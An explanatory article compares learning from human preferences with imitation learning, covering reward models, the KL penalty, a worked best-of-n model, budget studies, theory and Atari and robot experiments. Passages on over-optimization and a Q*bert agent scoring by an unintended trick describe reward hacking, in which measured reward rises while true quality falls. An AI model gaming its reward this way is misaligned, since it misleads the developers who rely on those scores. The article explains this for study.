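# When preference feedback beats imitation: the role of judging being easier than demonstrating

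## Demonstrations, comparisons and the argument that links them

Developers train AI systems on human input in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person does the task and the system learns to reproduce what the person did. Each worked example is called a demonstration. In learning from preferences, the system does the task, a person picks the better of two attempts, and training makes the system more likely to produce attempts like the ones people pick. The language models behind chat assistants usually go through imitation first and preferences second, an order that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes as standard.

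The preference stage adds cost and complexity. The usual justification is that people can judge many things better than they can do them. For example, a diner who could not cook a meal can still tell whether it is good. A stronger version of the argument holds that preferences help only where this is true, so where people perform as well as they judge, a developer may as well collect only demonstrations. The two versions need different evidence, and telling them apart requires looking carefully at what each training method does.

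### One post, two kinds of label

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post that makes a good example. A twenty-year-old man has his first ever date the next day. He will pick the girl up and they will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous, so he wants tips on what to bring and what to do there.

To make a demonstration, someone writes a summary. In this dataset, that was the poster himself, and his summary mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, the beach, his terror, and the question of what to bring and do. To make a comparison, a hired rater reads the post and two finished summaries and picks one, without writing anything. For example, the first summary might come from a model trained only on demonstrations and mention a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and what to bring. The second might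 come from a model also trained on comparisons and mention the first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips, and the nerves. Most readers could choose between those two in a few seconds, and their choice would enter the training data as a single label.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the language-model form of imitation. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a large body of text. The model defines a policy π, which assigns each possible output y a probability π(y | x) given the prompt x. SFT adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average of log π(y | x) over the demonstrated pairs, here posts and their summaries. The resulting policy writes roughly the way the demonstrators wrote. Stiennon and colleagues point to two weaknesses in this objective. It does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice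 of synonym, and it favours putting probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the SFT model and goes on in three steps, which developers can repeat.

Preference methods begin by sampling outputs and sending them to raters in pairs. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the Reddit posters themselves, so raters sometimes compared a model's summary with a person's.

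They then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number r. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, the chance that the rater picks A is about 73%, and with two points it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). As Liu and colleagues stress, only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing and the zero point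 is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. Under this formula, an output can still score above those summaries.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it produces outputs with higher scores. The quantity that training maximizes is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

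If the policy gives a summary ten times the probability that the SFT model gave it, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β, which a higher reward has to offset. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps outputs close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here. A reward model is only an estimate of what raters like, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will drift towards outputs that it overrates. Over-optimization is when the learned reward rises while true quality falls.

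Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. In best-of-n, a developer samples n outputs and keeps the one that a judge or a reward model scores highest, without training the policy further.

This form of RLHF includes imitation, because training starts from the SFT model and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from it throughout. The question of whether preferences "add value" is therefore whether the final policy is better than one trained on demonstrations alone. A fair answer has to account for what else the developer could have bought with the same money.

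### Where the argument comes from

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this kind of training up to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Of their four stated aims, the one relevant here was to solve tasks where people can only "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their example was a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. A person at the controls cannot show such a robot how to move well, so there is nothing to imitate. But the same person can watch two short clips and say which is closer to the movement they want, and such comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The other aims were to let non-experts teach, to scale to large problems and to use little of the user's time.

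A year later, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made the same point using computational complexity. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input, which in practice often means quickly. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it could have found one. Irving and colleagues write H for the human's judgment, so a person who answers a question q directly gives H(q). A system that learns from those answers by supervised learning "cannot go beyond the training data", apart from correcting unsystematic errors. If the person only judges, the system can search for any answer x that makes H(q, x) true. Its abilities then depend on how well it can search, as long as the person can recognize a good answer. Irving and colleagues say that these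 are analogies.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest early statement of this argument. Its Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". The paper illustrates the complexity analogy with the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponential time in the worst case with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it.

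Leike and colleagues also give a reason why evaluation should be easier than demonstration, and it applies well beyond mathematics. Doing a task well requires solving the credit assignment problem, which means working out which of many past actions led to the result. To demonstrate good play in Go, a player must know, at least implicitly, which moves win games, while a judge only needs to see who won. Replacing demonstrations with reward modeling therefore moves credit assignment from the user to the learning algorithm. The same happens on a small scale in summarization, where Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scores only whole summaries and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to find out which tokens led to the score.

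They say the assumption fails for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If the only outputs are "yes" and "no", a person who can tell which is better already has the answer, so seeing the system's attempt doesn't help. They think the assumption holds again when the user also wants an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

Judging can also be harder than producing when good outputs are plentiful. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a case of this. A producer needs only one acceptable answer, while a judge has to classify any answer correctly. It is easy to write down two networks with different structures by giving one of them an extra link, but it can be hard to decide whether two large given networks share a structure. So how much easier judging is than producing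 depends on the task, and the difference should be largest where there are many possible outputs and good ones are rare.

Creative work looks like such a case, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap between judging and demonstrating is wider there, because an output must be new as well as good and novelty makes the search longer. This argument is only partly convincing, because novelty is also hard to judge. To certify that a picture is original, a judge has to know everything it might derive from, whereas a painter can make a derivative picture after looking at just one other.

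### The premises, and the word "only"

Put together, the argument has three premises.

1. Ceiling. A policy that imitates does about as well as its demonstrators, and no better.
2. Ranking. Raters can correctly rank outputs that are better than the ones they or the demonstrators produce.
3. Search. Training can find outputs that raters rank above the demonstrations.

If all three hold for a task, comparisons add value on that task. The reasoning is sound. Each premise needs some qualification.

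Demonstrators' ability limits a policy trained by imitation mainly where they make the same errors. If ten people each misspell a different word, the most probable spelling of every word is still the right one, so a policy that favours probable outputs will spell better than any of the ten. If all ten leave out the same important fact, the policy will leave it out too. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that imitators have typically surpassed people by acting faster and by smoothing out human inconsistencies.

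The original statements of the argument leave open whether the ceiling on imitation is the demonstrator's average or his best. Suppose a writer's summaries deserve between three and eight points out of ten and average six. A faithful imitator also averages about six. If the writer can tell his eights from his sixes, comparisons can push the policy towards eight every time, even though he never has to judge anything he couldn't have written. He has a judging advantage if the ceiling is his average, but not if it is his best. Much of the disagreement over the argument may come from this ambiguity.

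The claim that judging is easier than demonstrating is usually made about one person, who judges better than he performs. In practice the rater and the demonstrator are often different people. The Reddit posters wrote their own summaries, for example, and hired labelers compared them. Leike and colleagues count this in favour of feedback, since non-experts can often supply it, whereas demonstrations have to come from experts. But on this argument, feedback improves on a set of professional demonstrations only if the rater can tell the professional's work from something better. An amateur who can recognize only prose somewhat better than his own would add nothing.

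*Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that, in principle, anyone who can test candidates can also generate good ones, by proposing one after another until something passes. The difficulty is how many samples this takes. If an SFT model beats the demonstrations once in fifty samples, best-of-n with a few dozen samples will often be enough. If it does so once in a billion, best-of-n is impractical, and the developer has to rely on reinforcement learning to move the policy gradually towards good outputs. Human preference is also an approximate test, so selecting by it raises the expected quality of the output without guaranteeing it. During most of training, the test is the reward model rather than the rater, which introduces the risk of over-optimization.

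Comparisons can help where people judge better than they perform, but it does not follow that they help only there. That stronger claim needs a further premise, that comparisons cannot improve on demonstrations in any other way. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Leike and colleagues assert this. Christiano and colleagues also aim to use less of the user's time, which would be worthwhile even if the user could demonstrate the task perfectly. Leike and colleagues limit their assumption to "many tasks" and say nothing about the rest.

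The stronger claim is easy to refute if it is false, since it would take only one task where raters have no judging advantage and comparisons still beat an equal investment in demonstrations. The difficulty is in showing that raters have no judging advantage, which requires defining what it means for judging to be "easier" than demonstrating.

### What "easier" can mean

Leike and colleagues allow "easier" to mean less labor, less effort, fewer required insights or lower formal complexity. For human raters, it helps to distinguish whether judging takes less effort, requires less skill or produces fewer errors.

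When people say that picking is easier than writing, most mean that it takes less effort. Liu and colleagues mean this when they say that comparing two candidate responses is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Even an expert who could write the ideal answer would save time by choosing.

The argument needs judging to be easier in the sense that it takes less skill than demonstrating. The clearest case is in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a work on teaching robots from human comparisons, which discusses people with paralysis who use a lower-body exoskeleton. They cannot demonstrate the walk they want, but they can compare two walks. The difference in skill is less sharp in language tasks, because nearly every rater can write something.

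Less error means that people make fewer or smaller mistakes when they judge than when they perform. A skilled writer may draft carelessly but compare drafts reliably. Christiano and colleagues report that people gave more consistent comparisons than numerical scores. This finding is often used to support the claim that comparisons are easier, but it compares two kinds of judgment, not judgment with demonstration. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for errors in comparisons, fitting their reward model on the assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.

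The case for using preference feedback in Llama 2, the language model that Meta released in 2023, includes all three arguments. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) summarizes it, preference labels reduce the discrepancies between annotators that cause problems in SFT (error), they are much easier to give than demonstrations are to write (effort), and annotators can judge outputs that are better than any they could write themselves (skill). Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

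One way to separate these explanations is to imagine a developer with unlimited free demonstrations. Savings in effort would no longer matter, and random error would mostly average out. Lack of skill would still matter, because collecting more demonstrations from people who cannot do a task does not show how to do it. With a real budget, it is harder to say which method is better, and preferences do not always come out ahead. Comparisons may be cheaper to collect without making learning cheaper overall, because each one carries little information next to an expert demonstration, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* describes as an important limitation. A choice between two outputs yields at most one bit, while a written summary shows the learner every word of a good answer.

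### A fact about raters and a fact about networks

The judging advantage is the extent to which a person can tell better outputs from worse ones beyond the level he can produce himself. It differs from the learnability gap, the idea that a network may need less data to learn to score outputs than to learn to produce good ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers the learnability gap as its best explanation of why fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning tends to beat adjusting the policy directly on the same comparisons. Both methods use the same raters and labels, so how well the raters write can't explain the difference in performance.

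The literature often conflates how difficult a task is with how many examples a network needs to learn it. Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and conclude that the network that predicts the judge's verdicts can be less capable than the debaters and can learn from less data. The conclusion about data may well be true, but it needs another step to follow from the assumption about difficulty. Leike and colleagues make a similar inference more cautiously when they suggest, by analogy with Assumption 2, that learned reward functions might generalize more easily than learned behavior.

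*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that researchers use the common term "generation-verification gap" for several different things: the gap between recalling a fact and recognizing it, the gap between solving a problem and checking the solution, and a similar gap in matters of taste. All of these concern what models can do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that checking is easy only once somebody has specified what counts as correct, which applies to people too. Raters who compare summaries need instructions, and somebody has to be good enough at the task to write them.

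People may judge better than they demonstrate, and networks may learn to score more easily than to generate, but either advantage can exist without the other. If a team of professional editors writes exactly as well as it judges, but a scoring network learns faster than a writing network, the editors' comparisons could still produce a better policy than a limited supply of their demonstrations. It would then be wrong to say that preference feedback wins only when people find judging easier than demonstrating. Exoskeleton users cannot give demonstrations, so their comparisons help even if scoring a walk is no easier for a network to learn than walking. Most trials of RLHF fall somewhere between these cases. The raters probably judge a little better than they write, and scoring may be easier for a network to learn than writing, so a win over SFT could come from either advantage.

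## A formal model of when judgments add to demonstrations

A short calculation shows how good raters have to be before their judgments add anything to demonstrations. It uses invented numbers to illustrate which quantities matter and how they trade off.

### Keeping the best of several outputs

We measure output quality on a scale where the demonstrators' work averages 0. A model that imitates them will usually average slightly lower, because it copies imperfectly. We assume the quality of its outputs follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, which measures how widely quality varies. If m = −0.2 and s = 1, about 42% of the imitator's outputs are still better than the demonstrators' average.

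The developer now has a judge who scores each output. The scores have correlation r with true quality, where r is a single number, distinct from the reward function r(x, y). A judge with r = 1 ranks everything correctly, one with r = 0 is guessing, and one with negative r tends to prefer the worse output. The developer runs best-of-n with this judge, and the expected quality of the chosen output follows in three steps.

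1. Rescale the judge's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They now behave like n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest draw has an expected value c(n), which is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.
2. If two normally distributed quantities correlate at r, a case that lies z standard deviations above average on one lies r·z standard deviations above average on the other, on average. So an output with score z has expected quality m + r·s·z.
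3. The chosen output has an expected score of c(n), so c(n) takes the place of z.

Expected quality of the chosen output = m + c(n)·r·s

| Judge's r | How often he picks the better of two random outputs | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 53% | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| −0.1 | 47% | −0.26 | −0.38 | −0.52 |

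Any positive r improves on the imitator's −0.2. To beat the demonstrators, c(n)·r·s has to exceed the 0.2 lost in copying, which requires an r above 0.11 with 16 samples and above 0.35 with two. A negative r makes the results worse, and extra samples worsen them further because a wider search finds more of what a mistaken judge favors.

The gain is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. If the imitator gives nearly the same answer every time, s is close to zero, and even a perfect judge gains little by choosing among its answers.

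The r in the formula describes the whole judging process, which may involve many people. If 25 raters each have r = 0.1 and make independent errors, the average of their scores correlates with quality at 0.45, and the result of picking the best of 16 rises from −0.02 to 0.59. But if the 25 share a mistaken taste that gives each of them r = −0.1, averaging removes their independent errors and not the shared one, so their pooled r is −0.45 and the result falls to −0.99. A reward model fitted to many raters' comparisons averages in a similar way, so it can judge better than any single rater when their errors are independent and worse when they share a mistaken taste.

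### Testing the word "only"

Preferences seem able to improve on imitation even where people judge no better than they perform. The judge with r = 0.6 raises the average to 0.86. If the demonstrators' own work has a spread of 1, about one in five of their pieces is already that good. So to reach that average, a demonstrator acting as judge would only have to recognize their own better work about seven times in ten.

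The claim holds exactly for a writer who drafts many versions of everything and submits the best one he can identify. His demonstrations already reflect his judgment, and he cannot see any differences in quality that remain among them. If the imitator varies in the same way and also makes copying mistakes visible to the writer, his comparisons can remove the mistakes and raise its average from −0.2 to 0, but no further. His comparisons only repair the damage from imitation because he already writes as well as he judges. Hired writers working through a queue of prompts are probably not much like him.

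The claim is also stronger when the developer wants a large improvement. The formula assumes the judge is equally discerning at every level of quality, which real judges may not be. Suppose a judge can tell perfectly whether an output is above or below the imitator's average, but can't make any finer distinction. His r is 0.80, so the formula predicts 1.21 for the best of 16. But he picks at random among the above-average outputs and gets 0.60, and he would still get 0.60 from a million samples. To go higher, the developer needs someone who can rank the best outputs.

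r also changes during training. Suppose the developer trains the policy to produce what the judge picked, then samples and selects again. In the first round, r is 0.6 and quality reaches 0.86. In the second, the outputs are less familiar to the judge, so r drops to 0.3, and quality reaches 1.39. In the third, r is −0.2 and quality falls back to 1.04. (This assumes s stays at 1, which is generous because training tends to narrow the spread.) The judge prefers the new outputs to the old in every round, so a developer who watches only the judge's scores would not notice the fall. This is a small example of over-optimization. Nobody can work out r from the judge's scores alone, because that requires a better measure of quality.

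### What the same money would buy

Plain imitation is a weak baseline, because the money spent on judges could have bought more demonstrations. In this example, though, buying more demonstrations from the same people doesn't change much. At most, it closes the copying gap and raises the imitator to 0, which a judge with r above 0.11 already beats at n = 16.

Judging is less likely to beat imitation when the demonstrators are better. Suppose the same budget could hire experts whose work averages 1, and a model that imitates them also loses 0.2 in copying, so it averages 0.8. Judging then does better only if r is above 0.57. It averages 0.86 at r = 0.6 and 0.68 at r = 0.5.

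On this equal-budget reading, preferences beat demonstrations wherever a dollar of judging adds more quality than a dollar of demonstrating. That is much more defensible than the original claim, but it's close to a tautology, since "easier" now means "cheaper for the improvement it brings". Whether judging is easier in this sense depends on the rater's skill, but also on the price of his time, the variety in the model's outputs and the number of samples.

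The developer could also combine the two by running SFT on the outputs that the judge picked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that SFT cannot go beyond narrow or poor demonstrations, but points out that the supervised objective is the same whether the data are human answers, search results or samples filtered by a reward. So when an experiment compares SFT on weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning that has extra candidates, a gain that seems to come from the reward may come from the extra candidates. In the selection model, SFT on the best-of-16 outputs would come close to 0.86, even though the last training step is pure imitation.

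Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, directly tested how to split a budget of training examples between demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for DPO. They fine-tuned language models of up to about eight billion parameters on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school math. They used 100 to 20,000 examples in total and varied the share used for SFT from all to none. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, the best results came from giving a growing share to comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 examples with three quarters used for SFT.

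Earlier work found that the gains from SFT data follow a power law, so each further improvement takes many more demonstrations than the last. This would explain the pattern, because in the selection model the first demonstrations raise m quickly and later ones raise it very little. From then on, the budget is better spent on judgments.

Using the whole budget for comparisons worked badly, especially in math. The untuned model often answered math problems with a single word or phrase, and training on comparisons did not teach it to write out its steps in the required format. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT fixed this and raised scores on analytical benchmarks by 15–20%. In math, the best mix was still only modestly better than SFT alone.

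The study has two limits. A language model, GPT-4o, graded the summaries and the helpful answers and also produced the math training data, so parts of the experiment involved no human judgment. The source of the demonstrations also stayed fixed, so the study shows the effect of collecting more demonstrations but not of collecting better ones.

### How much a label carries

A comparison can carry at most one bit, and a fallible rater's comparison carries much less. If the two outputs are equally likely to be the better one before the rater answers, each choice by the judge with r = 0.6 conveys about an eighth of a bit. Each choice by the judge with r = 0.1 conveys about 0.003 bits, so it would take more than 300 of them to convey as much information as one choice by a perfect judge.

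The information in a written answer is its surprisal under the model, −log₂ π(y | x), and SFT reduces the average of this quantity. If a summary has 50 tokens and the model gave each of them a probability of one in four, the summary carries 100 bits. Raghavendra and colleagues quote $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written answer and $0.67 for a human comparison, though the two prices come from separate projects. At those prices, the same money buys either 100 bits from a written summary or at most about one bit from comparisons.

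Bits are a crude measure, though, because most of a demonstration's hundred bits concern wording that doesn't affect quality, while the comparison's one bit is entirely about which output is better. A model that doesn't yet know the format of a good answer can learn a lot from seeing one, but a model that already writes decent summaries learns little from another average summary and may gain more from finding out which of its own two attempts people prefer.

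The number of comparisons needed also depends on how pairs are chosen. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and a developer who draws pairs at random needs about 640 draws on average to see them all. A knockout tournament finds the best of the sixteen in 15 comparisons if the judge never errs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the one-bit limit in a lower bound on how many comparisons a learner needs when pairs come at random. It notes that choosing pairs well greatly reduces this number but requires immediate answers and reliable, consistent raters, which a developer who collects labels in batches may not have.

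### What the published theory assumes

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao worked out how many comparisons a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. They assumed that true quality is a weighted sum of d known features of the output, that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the comparisons cover the kind of output the best policy would produce. With n comparisons, the gap in quality between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. They also proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate across all such problems.

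Liu and colleagues give 4,096 as the number of features (d) in LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. At that size, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 only after about 410,000 comparisons. The constants in front of the rate are unspecified, so the rate alone doesn't determine how many comparisons are needed to reach a given error.

The guarantee also needs a cautious learner. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options where fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood and taking the top-scoring option falls at least 0.1 short of the best option's reward on average, however many comparisons the learner has. Estimated rewards are unreliable for options that raters rarely saw, so picking the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. Marking down options that the data barely cover fixes this. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty for drifting from the SFT model as a practical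 form of this caution.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is the important one for the argument about judging. If raters choose by that formula on the basis of true quality, they pick the better output more often than not in every pair, no matter how far both outputs exceed anything they could write. In other words, r is positive at every level of quality. The theorem therefore assumes that raters can judge such outputs, and shows that a learner can turn their judgments into a nearly optimal policy.

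Comparisons can also have an advantage over numerical ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models a harsh rater who gives an output of true quality q, between 0 and 1, an average score of q². This rater keeps outputs in the right order but shrinks the differences near the bottom, so outputs of quality 0 and 0.1 get average scores of 0 and 0.01. In the worst case, the shortfall of a policy learned from these ratings shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for unbiased comparisons. If the data cover only what the best policy would do, the shortfall from ratings may never go away.

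Ji and colleagues then gave the comparisons the same bias as the ratings. In a problem with two options, comparisons lost their provable advantage, and the learner needed fewer ratings than comparisons unless the ratings were very noisy. So the theoretical case for comparisons over ratings rests on the assumption that people are less biased when they compare than when they rate. Ji and colleagues think this is reasonable because comparisons work well in practice, but an assumption inferred from the method's success can't also explain that success.

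Recent theory on learning from demonstrations suggests that some of the weakness of SFT comes from its objective. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions with several acceptable answers, where the learner knows only that the correct way to score answers is one of a given set of candidates. Maximum-likelihood imitation can fail in this setting, but a different learning rule succeeds with a number of demonstrations that grows only as the logarithm of the number of candidates. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) extends such guarantees to imperfect demonstrators and lets the learner submit several responses and be scored on the best one. With two or more responses, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the demonstrator grows as 1/ε. The goal is still to match the demonstrator, so the ceiling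 on imitation is built into the problem.

Comparisons have no clear advantage in how fast error falls as labels are added. Under the rate Zhu and colleagues proved, the number of labels needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε². *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites results in which growth of 1/ε is enough once the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. But that objective is easier to meet, because the penalty keeps the best policy close to the starting one.

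### One set of edits, used both ways

Few theoretical results compare demonstrations with preferences on the same data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) does so using the edits people make to a model's drafts. An edited draft is a demonstration that SFT can copy. The user presumably also prefers it to the original, so DPO can learn from the pair.

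They assume that users tend to edit towards better text and that any edit has at least some chance of reaching the best answer. Their guarantee for SFT includes an error that more data won't remove. Its size depends on how far the original model is from the best policy and how often a single edit reaches the best answer. Their guarantee for DPO has no such error, though it needs data that cover the differences between policies. If users fix only half of what is wrong, SFT learns to write half-fixed drafts, whereas DPO can also learn the direction of improvement by comparing the draft with the edit. Users express a judgment by editing the draft, so nobody has to supply a separate one.

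Misra and colleagues tested this with language models as simulated users, each with a hidden list of stylistic preferences. A full editor applied all of them to every draft, and a partial editor applied only a random few. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the edits, then measured how much a full editor still had to change, relative to the length of the draft.

| Task and editor in training | No training | SFT | DPO |
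|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, full edits | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Summaries, partial edits | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Emails, full edits | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Emails, partial edits | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

On summaries, SFT lost almost all of its benefit when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. On emails, partial edits hurt it only a little. DPO did better than SFT on partial edits in both tasks, but its lead on summaries was smaller than the variation between training runs and disappeared when a different model played the user at test time. With full edits, where SFT should have been strongest, DPO still did better than SFT on emails but did worse than no training on summaries. Part of the problem may be that the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim their outputs.

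## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Games and simulated robots let researchers measure quantities that the selection model assumes. An Atari game keeps a score, and a physics simulator records how far a robot has travelled. Researchers can train the learner on judgments alone, without showing it that number, and then use the number to check whether the learner improved and how often the judge was right.

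### Comparing two-second clips

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare video clips of one to two seconds. They got a short description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds per pair. They could pick a clip, call a tie or say they couldn't compare the two. Training ran as a continuous loop of acting, comparing and refitting the reward model, so the contractors saw better attempts over time.

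The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making legged robots run. On all eight, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers also tested a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a walking robot task called Ant. There they were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

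Agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The simulated rater's choices were based only on that reward, so the gain can't have come from good judgment. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behavior that usually comes before a reward.

The results in seven Atari games were more mixed. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, but not on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human comparisons did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game that gives points for overtaking, the agent taught by people beat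 the agent trained on the score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, but the contractors rewarded it for getting closer to the car in front.

The researchers had already decided what counted as good, and the contractors only had to judge which clip better met that standard. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run.

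Christiano and colleagues showed that comparisons can often replace a score. They did not train an agent on demonstrations, so they did not test whether comparisons beat imitation.

### Why nobody demonstrated the backflip

The backflip is the exception because there was nothing to imitate. The researchers themselves taught Hopper to flip, land upright and flip again with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. With 800 comparisons they taught another robot to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars.

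An imitation learner needs a record of what the demonstrator did in each situation, expressed as actions the learner can take. Hopper's action is a set of three numbers that drive its joints, and the simulator needs a new set at every time step. In these robot tasks, a 1.5-second clip covered 15 to 60 steps, so a person controlling Hopper would have to choose all three numbers 10 to 40 times a second. Hopper has one leg and no arms, so knowing how to move their own body would not help them choose.

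People can still show a robot what a backflip looks like. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) taught Hopper to do one from a single video, first of a Hopper that could already do it and later of a person on YouTube. Raters compared 0.3-second segments of the robot's behavior with the matching segments of video and scored their similarity from 1 to 5. A network trained on those scores supplied the reward. The YouTube video showed the goal but not the actions the robot should take, so raters had to judge how the person's movements corresponded to the robot's.

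The backflip is a clear example of a judging advantage, because the people teaching it could barely perform the task with the robot's body but could almost always recognize success.

### Learning from ranked failures

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, compared rankings with imitation directly. Their method, T-REX, starts from a set of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward function r that gives each state of the game a number, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If R(τ) is the sum of r over all the states in a demonstration τ, training minimizes

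L = −Σ log [ e^R(better) / (e^R(worse) + e^R(better)) ]

where the outer sum runs over ranked pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for summaries, with a total over many states in place of a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains a new agent to collect as much of this reward as it can, with no further human input.

For each Atari game, the researchers took 12 complete games from an agent at different stages of its training, all played well below a good standard. Twelve games make only 66 pairs, so they cut the games into snippets of 50 to 100 observations and trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets, labeling each snippet by the rank of the game it came from. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network.

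The hope was that whatever separates bad play from mediocre play also separates mediocre play from good play. This seems to have held in Space Invaders. The network gave its highest reward to a screen with every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations.

The table gives the scores of the best demonstration, an agent that imitated the demonstrations, and T-REX agents trained with rankings based on the true score or made by people.

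| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by people | Share of pairs people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
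| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

When the demonstrations were ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best one in seven of the eight games and at least doubled its score in four. The Q\*bert result is less impressive than it looks because the agent found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game.

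The design favored T-REX in one respect, because it paired a half-trained demonstrator with perfect rankings taken from the game's own score. The results show that, in this setting, a network can turn correct rankings of bad play into a reward that leads to better play, but not whether people could supply those rankings.

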